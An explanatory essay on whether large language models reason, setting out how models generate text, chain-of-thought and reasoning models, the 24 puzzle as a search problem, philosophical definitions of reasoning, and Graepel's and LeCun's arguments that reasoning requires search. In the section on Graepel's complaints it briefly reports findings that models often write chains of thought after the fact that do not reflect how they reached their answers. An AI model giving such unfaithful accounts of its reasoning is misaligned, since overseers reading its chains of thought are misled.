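# Whether large language models reason, and the argument that reasoning is search

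## How a language model produces an answer, and what search is

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. When a user types a question, the model continues the text with an answer, and on a hard question it often writes pages of working first. Many people call this reasoning, though others disagree, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) described the science as "far from settled".

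One argument that language models do not reason starts from an old idea in artificial intelligence, that reasoning is a kind of search. On this view, reasoning about a problem means considering alternatives, working out where each one leads and choosing among them based on the results. A program that writes a single line of text from left to right does none of this, the argument goes, so it does not reason, however good the text is. The machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun makes a similar argument, as does Thore Graepel, who co-created the Go program AlphaGo and founded the London laboratory that Constantin (2026) profiles in *Metis Reasoning*. Judging the argument requires some knowledge of how a language model produces an answer and what computer scientists mean by search.

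### Tokens and the forward pass

Language models read and write text as tokens. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, defines a token as a model's atomic unit of text, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Solar Open 2, from the Korean company Upstage, has 196,608, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). It also has 250 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. During training, developers run the network on enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

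One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. The input is all the text so far, meaning the user's question plus anything the model has already written. The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A separate rule uses these probabilities to pick one token, the program adds it to the end of the text, and the next forward pass takes the longer text as input. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes. Nothing in this loop deletes a token, so a model can write "that was wrong" after a mistake but cannot remove the mistake from the text.

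Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers. Solar Open 2 has 48, each working on the output of the one before, and the text goes through all 48 whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a hard sum. Longer texts take more computation per pass but add no layers. In many large models, a pass uses only part of the network. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the usual design, called mixture of experts, in which a gating function sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Solar Open 2 uses 15 billion of its 250 billion parameters per token; the larger version of V4, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion. If a model compares alternatives before writing a token, it has to do so within those layers or in text it has already written.

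The rule that picks the token is called a decoding rule. The simplest is greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token. The usual alternative is sampling, a weighted lottery in which a token with probability 0.3 wins three times in ten. A setting called temperature, T, makes the lottery more or less lopsided. The network gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, and the token's probability is

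pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose the model is choosing among only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the top token has a probability of about 67%. This falls to 51% at T = 2 and rises to 87% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

### Chains of thought and reasoning models

In the simplest use, a model gives its answer straight away. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that a model can solve more problems if it writes out intermediate steps first. One of their word problems concerns a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. When the prompt contained a sample question with a bare answer, the model replied that 27 apples were left. When the sample answer included its intermediate steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and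 gave the right answer. Wei and colleagues called this intermediate text a chain of thought. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, putting eight worked examples in the prompt raised the score of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% without changing its parameters.

Writing out the steps helps partly because every token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so the model can work out 23 − 20 in one place and use the 3 later. A longer chain also means more passes, and so more inference-time computation, which is the computation spent on answering a question rather than training. But more passes alone did not improve accuracy in these experiments. When Wei and colleagues had LaMDA, an older Google model, write a row of dots in place of the steps, it scored 6.4% on GSM8K, against 6.5% with no chain and 14.3% with a real one.

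Wei and colleagues had to coax the chains out with examples. Developers have since trained models to write long chains unprompted, and these are the reasoning models. The main training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as training on tasks with outcomes that can be verified, such as mathematical problems. DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model in training, R1-Zero, wrote 16 responses, each with working and a final answer. A program compared the answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code on a set of tests, and gave a reward for being right. (There was also a reward for putting the working between the required tags.) The training procedure then scored each response against its group:

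Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. Each right response then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the training step adjusts the parameters to make the right responses more probable and the wrong ones less. Training did not grade the intermediate steps. During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, and it began writing "wait" and going back over earlier steps.

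Reasoning models now write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, according to *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). V4 has three reasoning settings, from "Non-think" to "Think Max". Reinforcement learning only changes the parameters, so a reasoning model still produces its chain in the same loop as any other language model, with one forward pass per token.

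### The 24 puzzle and the vocabulary of search

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) tests language models on puzzles such as making 24 from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each number exactly once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. This puzzle is small enough to work through completely, which makes it convenient for defining terms.

A state is a situation that can arise while solving the problem. In this puzzle, it is the collection of numbers still available, so the starting state is 4, 9, 10, 13. A step replaces two of the numbers with the result of an operation on them. The goal is a state containing only the number 24. Sharon writes a search problem as a triple (s₀, O, G), where s₀ is the starting state, O is a function that gives the states one step away from any state, and G is a test for whether a state is a solution. Applying O to the starting state,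 and then repeatedly to the resulting states, produces a tree of possibilities. Each path from the root to a tip is one way of playing the puzzle to the end.

Four numbers make 6 pairs. Each pair a and b allows 6 operations, because order matters in subtraction and division: a + b, a × b, a − b, b − a, a ÷ b and b ÷ a. That gives 36 possible first steps. Each first step leaves three numbers, which make 3 pairs and allow 18 second steps. The last two numbers allow 6 third steps. The whole tree has 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences, including a few that are invalid because they divide by zero.

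One solution starts with 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. Then 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4 and 6, and 6 × 4 = 24.

The first step 4 + 9 = 13 is a dead end. It leaves 10, 13 and 13, and none of the 108 ways to continue from there gives 24; the closest is 13 × 13 ÷ 10, which is 16.9. The arithmetic is correct, and the problem only shows up in later steps. Only 7 of the 36 possible first steps can still lead to 24, and only 9 of the 3,888 full sequences reach it. Yao and colleagues found that when GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, wrote chains of thought for puzzles of this type, about 60% of the chains had already failed after the first step.

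A computer can try all 3,888 sequences, but trying every sequence quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. If a step is ℓ tokens of ordinary language, the number of possible steps is, as Sharon notes, roughly the vocabulary size raised to the power ℓ. For ten-token steps in Solar Open 2's vocabulary, that is about 10⁵³. These are too many to list, so a search needs some way to pick out the few worth following up.

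Two learned functions commonly guide the search. A policy gives each possible next step a probability, so the search can start with the promising ones. A value function estimates how good an unfinished position is, so the search can drop poor ones early. Even a crude estimate can save work. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 are obviously too small to make 24. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) describes systems in which a language model serves as both policy and value function. The search also uses a verifier, which is whatever checks a finished or partial answer, such as a pocket calculator for the 24 puzzle.

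Search means generating alternative steps, following where they lead, judging the results and choosing a step based on that judgement. A language model already has one ingredient, a policy, since each forward pass gives a probability to every possible next token. Sampling from the policy is not yet search, because it picks one token and drops the others without examining where they would have led.

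### Two meanings of "greedy"

Critics often call language models greedy, but the word has two meanings. Greedy decoding, as described above, means always taking the most likely token. Greedy search means taking the step that looks best now and never returning to an alternative. A greedy searcher who opens with 4 + 9 = 13 must use 10, 13 and 13 from then on. When Sharon says that chain of thought proceeds greedily, he means that it commits to one line of solution.

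Whether a model picks tokens greedily does not determine whether it goes back and tries another solution. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token, but it might still write 4 + 9 = 13, fail to find a solution from there, write that this fails, and start again with 10 − 4. A model sampling at a high temperature might start with 4 + 9 = 13 and continue to a wrong answer without trying another first step.

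People no longer usually run reasoning models with greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest word. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that providers usually suggest a temperature between 0.6 and 1, partly to encourage the exploration of other lines of reasoning. Another reason is that reasoning models tend to get stuck repeating themselves under greedy decoding. Roush and colleagues ran six open-weight reasoning models, none larger than about 30 billion parameters, on 123 problems from two contests, AIME and HMMT. The models solved 30.6% of the problems with greedy decoding and 42.4% with sampling at temperature 0.6 and a standard rule for cutting off very unlikely tokens. On this set and a second one, between 50% and 61% of the greedy chains ended in a loop.

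Much of the benefit of randomness may just come from escaping the loops, so that gap doesn't prove that randomness makes a model explore. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) similarly argues that temperature should ideally control how much a chain explores, but that in practice people have to raise it just to stop the repetition. The objection that a model commits to a single line of solution applies at any temperature.

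Some researchers hold that reasoning requires search and that a language model writing out one line of text does not search. Others reply that reasoning need not be search, or that language models do search. This section compares four ways of producing an answer: following one line without going back; backtracking, which abandons a failed line and resumes from an earlier point; making many attempts in parallel; and tree search, which keeps an explicit record of the positions explored and chooses which one to extend next.

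## What counts as reasoning

Whether a language model reasons depends partly on how reasoning is defined, and philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists define it differently. Under some definitions, a system reasons if its answers are good. Others concern how the system produced its answers. A few, mostly from philosophy, concern whether the system accepts a conclusion because it regards something else as supporting it.

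Four cases help compare the definitions, because people can agree on what happens in each and still disagree about whether it is reasoning. In the first, a giant lookup table holds a good answer to every question anyone could ask. In the second, a program solves the 24 puzzle by trying all 3,888 sequences. In the third, a chess master glances at a position and immediately sees the right move. In the fourth, a student follows somebody else's proof line by line and never considers an alternative.

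### Judging by the output

On the simplest definition, a system reasons if it can answer questions that people need reasoning to answer. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block objected to similar definitions of intelligence by describing a giant lookup table. He imagined programmers who store in a machine every sensible conversation that could fit into a fixed time, such as an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would converse as well as a person, yet Block concluded that it had no intelligence of its own, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

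A small table is easy to build. There are only 1,820 ways to choose four numbers from 1 to 13, counting repeats, so a file of a few dozen kilobytes could hold a solution to every 24 puzzle in that range, or a note that there isn't one. A table for ordinary language would be too large to exist. Solar Open 2's vocabulary allows about 10⁵²⁹ different sequences of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ were a meaningful question, the table would need about 10¹²⁹ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

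Block's case shows that a system can give good answers without reasoning, but good answers can still be evidence of reasoning. A system that fits in a data centre and handles a huge range of new questions must be doing something other than looking up whole answers.

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) defend a behavioural view of language models. They point out that reasoning models solve problems by writing out steps, testing them and correcting some of them. People also learn to reason by imitating others, and often use a method without knowing why it works. Kempt and Lavie conclude that understanding helps with reasoning but isn't required for it, and that imitating the process of thinking a problem through can be reasoning. They accept that this kind of reasoning is brittle and differs from much human reasoning, but count it as one part of what people do when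 they reason.

Kempt and Lavie's definition of reasoning is less behavioural than it looks. It requires a reasoner to solve problems, or find out something new, through its "own intellectual capacity". A lookup table solves problems through its programmers' capacity, but nobody could discover this without looking inside it, because its answers wouldn't show it, and neither would its written steps if the programmers had stored those too. Kempt and Lavie also say that we could call what language models do reasoning "without any further information about the system". That is a sensible starting point, but further information about language models is available.

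Kempt and Lavie also mention Philip Johnson-Laird and Marco Ragni's proposal to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation seems human. Johnson-Laird and Ragni would give the program psychological tests of reasoning and ask it how it understands its own reasoning. They would also examine its source code, a step that would be unnecessary if only output mattered.

### Judging by the process

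The oldest process definition, which comes from logic, is that reasoning means deriving conclusions from premises by valid rules. A rule is valid if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. For example, *modus ponens* lets us infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q". Quanta Magazine uses an everyday version, in which reasoning means reaching a sound conclusion through steps that logically follow from each other. This definition fits mathematical proofs well, but it leaves out a mechanic who hears a clicking noise and concludes that the battery is flat, since the noise could have another cause. It also leaves out bad reasoning, such as that of a student who makes a logical mistake halfway through an exam answer.

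The psychologist Johnson-Laird argued that people mostly reason with mental models rather than by applying rules of this kind. On his theory, a person imagines a situation in which the premises are true, draws a conclusion from it, and then looks for a counterexample, a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Suppose all the nurses in a room are cyclists and some of the cyclists are vegetarians. A person can easily picture a vegetarian nurse and conclude that some of the nurses are vegetarians. A more careful reasoner notices that the vegetarian cyclists might all be teachers, and drops the conclusion. Looking for counterexamples is a kind of search, though through possible situations rather than possible next steps.

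In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, proposed that people and computers solve problems by search, which means generating structures of symbols and progressively changing them until one passes the test for a solution. The possible structures make up a problem space, which for the 24 puzzle consists of all the states in the tree. The search is heuristic if the solver uses information about the problem to decide what to try next. In 1980 Newell proposed that all human goal-directed thinking with symbols, including logical reasoning, takes place in problem spaces.

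Newell and Simon used the word "search" more broadly than many people who now argue about language models. One of their examples is solving AX + B = CX + D for X. A competent solver subtracts CX from both sides, then subtracts B, then divides by A − C, without making false starts or comparing alternative steps. Newell and Simon still called this a search, with a tree that has only one branch. The argument that a single line of working cannot be a search therefore depends on a narrower definition than theirs, one that requires comparing alternatives.

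They also denied that more search means more intelligence. In their view, a solver has to search only where it lacks knowledge, and one that knows enough goes straight to the goal.

In *Thinking and Deciding*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron divides thinking into search and inference. His example is a college student with room for one more course. She searches for possibilities (a course on the Soviet Union, another on recent American history), for goals (an interesting subject, a manageable workload) and for evidence (a friend's report of heavy reading and a twenty-page paper). In inference, she uses the evidence to strengthen or weaken each possibility in light of her goals. Baron is defining thinking, which is wider than reasoning, and he says explicitly that inference is only part of it. A critic who equates reasoning with search and one who equates it with inference could each be describing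 half of what Baron means by thinking.

Search and inference may not be separate, though. *Thinking = Inference + Search + Inference*, a reply to Baron, presents a logic-based model in which search is itself reasoning, done backward from the goal. Someone trying to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13 might reason that 24 is 6 × 4, so they need a 6 and a 4, which they can get from 10 − 4 and 13 − 9. Each step is an inference, and together the steps are also a search, which is far shorter than trying 3,888 sequences.

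In 2011, the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou proposed the loosest of the process definitions, that reasoning is manipulating knowledge one already has to answer a new question. This includes logical deduction, but also much simpler operations. In one of Bottou's examples, engineers train a network to tell whether two pictures show the same face, which needs only data that is easy to collect, and then reuse part of it in a system that identifies the person in a picture. Joining the trained parts in a new way gives answers that neither part could give alone. Bottou placed this kind of recombination on a continuum that runs up to full logical inference, so on this account reasoning comes in degrees.

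### Judging by the reasoner's relation to its reasons

Philosophers tend to require more of reasoning than a process with the right structure. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argued that people confuse reasoning with argument or proof. An argument is a pattern of claims, whereas reasoning, for Harman, is a procedure for revising one's beliefs, and it removes beliefs as well as adding them. *Modus ponens* has no exceptions as a rule of logic, but it is a poor rule for revising beliefs. Someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, may find q absurd, and it is then reasonable to give up one of the earlier beliefs. Even when q is not absurd, there may be no point in believing it, because a finite mind would fill up with trivia if it drew every conclusion it could.

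Language models don't fit this account neatly. A model's generation loop never deletes a token, so if the model revises anything, the revision has to appear as a change in which earlier statements the later text relies on. It is also disputed whether models have beliefs at all.

Harman's account also leaves a gap, since a person's beliefs can change in ways that aren't reasoning. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but he does not infer the suffering from the fun. According to Boghossian, this is because the depressive does not regard the fun as support for the conclusion. Boghossian's "taking condition" is that any inference "necessarily involves the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion".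 The thinker must also draw the conclusion for that reason. The condition allows for bad reasoning, because a thinker can be wrong about what supports what.

It also explains why an ordinary person could not infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but someone who has not seen the proof cannot see that it does. Boghossian makes an exception for people like the mathematician Ramanujan, who found many more facts about numbers obvious than the rest of us do. A machine that went directly from the axioms to the theorem might be perfectly reliable and still not be inferring.

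"Taking" is hard to define. Treating it as a belief that the premises support the conclusion raises two problems. First, a child playing hide-and-seek might see a friend's bicycle against a tree and work out that the friend must be hiding somewhere else. The child is surely reasoning, but may have no idea what a premise is. Second, the view leads to a regress, which Lewis Carroll set out in a story that Harman retells. A tortoise accepts A and B but refuses to accept Z, which follows from them. Achilles persuades it to accept one more premise, that if A and B are true then so is Z, but it still refuses Z. Adding premises never helps, so at some point a reasoner simply has to draw the conclusion.

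Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, answers that taking is often tacit and ultimately rests on intuition rather than further inference. A tennis player may intend to use a backhand for any ball on the left. That general intention guides each stroke without the player having to deduce anything during a rally.

Critics have challenged both sides of the condition. Wright (2012) objects to tying inference to new beliefs, since one can infer from a supposition, or from a claim one thinks false and hopes to refute. This objection matters for search because someone who explores the opening 4 + 9 = 13 wants to know what would follow from it, and need not believe that it is a good move. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, agrees that people can infer from suppositions.

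Hilary Kornblith, whose view Boghossian discusses, thinks inference requires much less. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for an animal it has learned is harmless. Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the bird's representations of the world interact on the basis of their content. Boghossian replies that the depressive's thoughts interact this way too. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, take an intermediate position: the core of inference is a transition between mental representations, guided by rules built into the architecture of the cognitive system, and such guidance is enough for implicit taking. This account doesn't obviously exclude machines, but one would have to find out whether a given machine contains such representations and rules.

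Boghossian excludes machines because he is interested in inference as something for which we can hold the thinker responsible. We do not hold machines responsible for their reasoning; at most we blame the people who design, build or use them. This reason has little to do with how machines work, and he says that he is stipulating this sense of "inference". The stipulation is reasonable for a theory of human rationality, but it settles very little about language models, since one could accept it and still ask whether a model works its answers out.

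Boghossian quotes Philip Pettit, who wrote in 2007 that a robot cannot ask itself whether two claims are consistent and let the answer guide what it goes on to believe. This reason for excluding robots is easier to test, because reasoning models now often write such questions in their chains of thought, and experiments can check whether the questions guide what follows.

### Where the verdicts look wrong

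Applied to the four cases, the definitions give these results.

| Definition | Lookup table | Program trying all 3,888 sequences | Chess master | Student with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | Yes | Yes, on this puzzle | Yes | Only if she can answer questions about it |
| Valid rules | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mental models | No | No | No | Only if she looks for counterexamples |
| Heuristic search | No | Search, but blind | Hardly any | No |
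| Search plus inference | No | In part | Hardly any | Inference only |
| Recombined knowledge | No | Yes | Probably | In part |
| Revised beliefs | No | No | Yes | Yes, if her beliefs change |
| Taking condition | No | No | If she takes the position to support the move | If she sees why each line follows |

The program is a problem for the view that reasoning is just search. It considers every alternative, follows each one to the end, checks the result and never gives up too early, but it does all this mindlessly. Newell and Simon thought intelligence lay in choosing well what to try next, and this program does not choose. If the program doesn't reason, then search is not enough for reasoning, and a language model connected to a search procedure would not automatically count as reasoning either.

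Under the search definitions, a chess master who recognises a good move without searching perceives it and does not reason her way to it, and many people would accept that. Newell and Simon estimated that a master can recognise around 50,000 patterns, and thought that this recognition could replace much of the search. But if someone asks the master why the move is good, she will probably explain that the knight is pinned and the king has no escape. If she chose the move because of those facts, she meets the taking condition. She may instead have made up the explanation afterwards, and we can't tell which from her fluent answer. People who read a model's chain of thought have the same problem.

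The student is the hardest case for a search definition, because following a proof is a standard example of reasoning and she considers no alternatives. A defender of search could reply that the mathematician who found the proof did the reasoning, or that a student who checks a line looks for ways it could fail. The second reply is plausible for a careful student, but it makes the search hard to see from outside, and the same might then be true of a language model. The taking condition distinguishes a student who sees why each line follows from one who copies out the same proof and accepts each line without seeing why. The search definitions don't make this distinction.

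The student is still reasoning even if they need the page. As Boghossian notes, nobody can hold a long proof in mind, so people write the steps down and look back at them. Following the philosopher Tyler Burge, he argues that memory here only preserves the earlier steps, and that the proof still rests on the steps themselves. A language model that reads 23 − 20 = 3 from its own earlier text uses the page in a similar way, so its dependence on written text is no reason to deny that it reasons.

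### Disputes about the word and disputes about the facts

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell cares most about generality. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, Mitchell calls reasoning an umbrella term that covers deduction, induction, analogy, common sense and more. These typically have abstraction in common. Someone who can reason about addition can do any sum, and can quickly learn to add in another number base. Mitchell contrasts reasoning with memorisation, in which a model matches a problem to similar ones in its training data.

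Researchers can test this claim about process by looking at output. In an experiment Mitchell describes, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 what short Python programs would print. Python counts the items in a list from zero, and the researchers invented a version that counts from one but is otherwise the same. GPT-4 did very well on real Python and much worse on the invented version, although a human programmer would presumably adapt with little trouble. GPT-4 still often did better than chance on the changed tasks, and Wu and colleagues placed memorisation and reasoning on a continuum rather than concluding that it was only memorising.

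GPT-4 is an old model, so its failures are weak evidence about current ones. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. It cannot have memorised the solution, because nobody had found one, but it could have assembled it from methods in its training data. Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in AI planning, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, a model combines parts of the many examples it has absorbed into a plausible result. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the same magazine that the model reasons as a human would.

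Part of this disagreement is about the word "reasoning". On Bottou's definition, a model reasons if it combines pieces of what it knows to answer a question that nobody had answered. Kambhampati and Bottou could agree on every detail of what happens inside the model and still disagree about whether to call it reasoning. The program that tries all 3,888 sequences is a clearer example, because anyone can read its code and know exactly what it does, yet no experiment could show whether it "really" reasons.

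Other parts are questions of fact, such as whether a model does about as well on altered versions of a problem as on the familiar ones, whether the network compares several continuations before it writes a token, and whether the written steps affect the answer. None of this depends on how anyone defines reasoning. The claim that reasoning must involve search mixes the two kinds of question, since it includes a definition of reasoning and a description of what language models do.

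Mitchell has since partly moved away from asking whether the models reason as people do. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she regards AI as an "alien intelligence" with its own mechanisms, and thinks researchers should study it with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals. Tal Linzen, who works at New York University and Google, told Quanta that one wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not one calls that reasoning.

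The process matters even to someone who only wants reliable answers. The file of 1,820 stored puzzles and the program that tries every sequence give equally good answers for numbers from 1 to 13, but only the program works if one of the numbers is 14.

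## The argument that reasoning is search, premise by premise

The argument against language models has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To reason is to work out what the alternatives lead to and to choose accordingly.
2. Working this out requires search.
3. A language model generating text does not search.
4. So a language model generating text does not reason.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Premises 1 and 2 are about reasoning in general, and we can test them on people. Premise 3 is a factual claim about one kind of machine. The conclusion covers only a model generating text, so it leaves open whether a language model combined with a separate search program reasons.

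Defenders of the argument mean different things by premise 2. The strongest version is that reasoning is nothing more than search. The program that mindlessly tries every sequence in the 24 puzzle counts against this version. A weaker version is that search is necessary for reasoning but may not be sufficient. The weakest is that search makes reasoning more reliable, as checking a sum makes arithmetic more reliable.

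The conclusion follows only if search is necessary for reasoning. If search only makes reasoning more reliable, a model that never searched could still reason, though less reliably. Showing that search improves a system's answers is not enough to show that search is necessary.

### Move 37

The best-known recent version of the argument is in Thore Graepel's essay *Don't Be Fooled: LLMs Don't Reason*, which MIT Technology Review published in October 2026. His main example is a move in the board game Go, made by the program AlphaGo in a five-game match in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals. Midway through the second game, AlphaGo put a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals thought a stone was close to wasted. Some people suspected a bug, according to 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), a Chinese account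 of the essay and the debate it started.

This was the 37th move of the game. Dean (2026) writes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that almost all the commentators agreed no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to respond and later lost the game, and AlphaGo won the match four games to one. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but this move had changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

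AlphaGo's policy network, trained on human games to predict expert moves, gave Move 37 a probability of about one in 10,000. A program that followed only this policy would almost never have chosen the move. But AlphaGo also searched by building a tree of thousands of possible continuations, and found that the move led to a better position. According to the summary of the essay's Japanese edition in ASCII.jp's *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？*, the move came from comparing how the game might go on, although people often tell the story as one about machine intuition.

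Graepel does not think the search did this alone, so he doesn't hold the boldest version of premise 2. He contrasts AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using rules that people had written. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second and looked six to eight moves ahead. Go has far too many possibilities for that, so AlphaGo needed its networks to pick out moves worth examining and evaluate the resulting positions. Graepel describes this using the distinction, popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. He thinks AlphaGo needed both.

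Move 37 shows that search can find a strong move that a policy rates as very unlikely. But the one-in-10,000 figure estimates how often a human expert would play the move, because the network had learned to predict human experts' moves. It does not measure how highly a network trained to pick winning moves would rate it. A Go teacher might know that hardly anyone plays a certain move and still think it is the best one. So Move 37 is good evidence that search makes a player stronger, but much weaker evidence that only search could have found the move.

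### Graepel's three complaints

Graepel regards a language model as a System 1 trained to an extreme. He accepts that a chain of thought helps, especially in mathematics and programming. But he says that it is still next-token prediction, run for longer, and that it adds no separate reasoning mechanism like AlphaGo's search.

This is his case for premise 3, but it is hasty. A computer running AlphaGo also repeats a simple kind of step, carrying out instructions on a chip. No single instruction is a search, but together they perform one. Next-token predictions may or may not combine in a similar way, and we can only find out by studying what the models do.

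Graepel also has three more specific complaints. One is that a language model keeps no explicit record of its beliefs that anybody could inspect, showing which hypotheses it is considering, how confident it is in each, what evidence it is weighing and which questions are still open. Another is that it does not separate what it knows from how it uses that knowledge, because both are tangled up in the same parameters. The last is that models often make up their chains of thought afterwards, having reached the answer by another route. (Quanta Magazine reports a related finding, that between 30% and 60% of the steps some open models wrote had little causal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.)

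These complaints are about records much more than they are about search. Consider a simple program for telling flu from pneumonia. It stores a probability for each illness, say 90% for flu and 10% for pneumonia, along with a separate rule for changing them, Bayes' theorem. A patient then has a positive result on a test that comes out positive in 80% of pneumonia cases and 10% of flu cases. The new probability of pneumonia is

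(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%.

Anyone can read this program's beliefs. Its knowledge is separate from the rule that uses it, and if it prints out its calculation, that calculation is how it reached 47%. It passes all three of Graepel's tests without searching. By contrast, a grandmaster who calculates several moves ahead in her head is searching, but nobody else can inspect what she has worked out, and she may misremember it afterwards.

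AlphaGo's game tree was both what it searched and an explicit record of everything it had worked out about the position, including its networks' outputs. Graepel wants a general reasoning system to keep a similar record for any subject, showing which claims are confirmed, doubtful or ruled out, and which questions are open. On this view, reasoning is a series of actions that change the record, such as drawing a conclusion, breaking up a problem, or deciding which question to ask or experiment to run next.

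In this system, language models could still propose ways to attack a problem, operate software tools and help assess whether the evidence supports a claim. But a separate judge would score each action by how much uncertainty it removed, and the system would change its beliefs only when the evidence supported the change. According to Constantin, the white paper from Graepel's company, Metis Reasoning, bases this approach partly on the work of the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who analysed inquiry as a kind of game in which the inquirer mixes deductions with questions.

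Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, is the standard measure of uncertainty, and a system could use it to choose a next step. Suppose a mechanic has four equally likely explanations for a fault, or 2 bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no test that separates two of the explanations from the other two removes 1 bit. A test for just one explanation removes 0.81 bits on average, because three times in four it only rules that one out. The mechanic should therefore start with the even split. Comparing tests by how much uncertainty each would remove on average is a search that looks only one step ahead, while AlphaGo looked much further.

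Graepel acknowledges that the open world is harder than Go, where both players can see the whole board and the rules never change. The judge looks like the hardest part to transfer from Go. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can learn from millions of finished games which positions are good. There is no such rule for deciding whether clinical notes support a diagnosis. If a language model does much of that judging, the record will be easy to inspect, but its contents will be only as reliable as the model.

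There is little evidence yet on whether the design works. Butcher (2026), in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*, reports that Metis has a prototype, which Graepel says can reason about PhD-level scientific problems. Scientists connected to the founders' biotechnology ventures had tried it, but the company had published no independent benchmarks. Graepel told Butcher that one can think of Metis as "a generalisation of AlphaGo". He also said that more scaling will never produce a reasoning trace that people can audit and trust, which could be true even if language models search extremely well.

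### LeCun's version

Yann LeCun praised Graepel's essay, but for a different reason. According to 机器之心, he stressed that real reasoning must involve search and that language models cannot do it. These claims are premise 2, in the form that makes search necessary for reasoning, and premise 3. Neither depends on whether anybody can audit the result.

LeCun set out the view behind this in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He describes a machine that can act in two modes. In Mode 1 it simply reacts, with a policy that goes straight from what the machine perceives to an action. In Mode 2 it plans. It proposes a sequence of actions, uses a world model (a learned simulator) to predict what each action would lead to, adds up the costs of the predicted states and revises the sequence to bring the total down. If s₀ is the current state and the world model predicts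 each later state as sₜ = Pred(sₜ₋₁, aₜ), then the machine looks for the actions a₁, …, a_T that minimise

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T).

LeCun considers this a form of reasoning, and possibly the most common form in people and animals. A system could answer questions the same way. It would have a function E(x, y) that measures how badly an answer y fits a question x, and it would look for the y with the lowest score instead of writing an answer one token at a time. In the 24 puzzle, E could be the distance between an expression's value and 24. The failed attempt 13 × 13 ÷ 10 would score 7.1, and the solution (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) would score 0.

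When the cost changes smoothly, the machine can optimise its plan without listing its options. It calculates which small adjustment would lower the cost fastest, makes that adjustment and repeats. It is fair to call this a search, because each revised plan is an alternative that the machine has simulated and evaluated. For problems made of separate moves, such as board games, LeCun turns to more familiar methods, including tree search.

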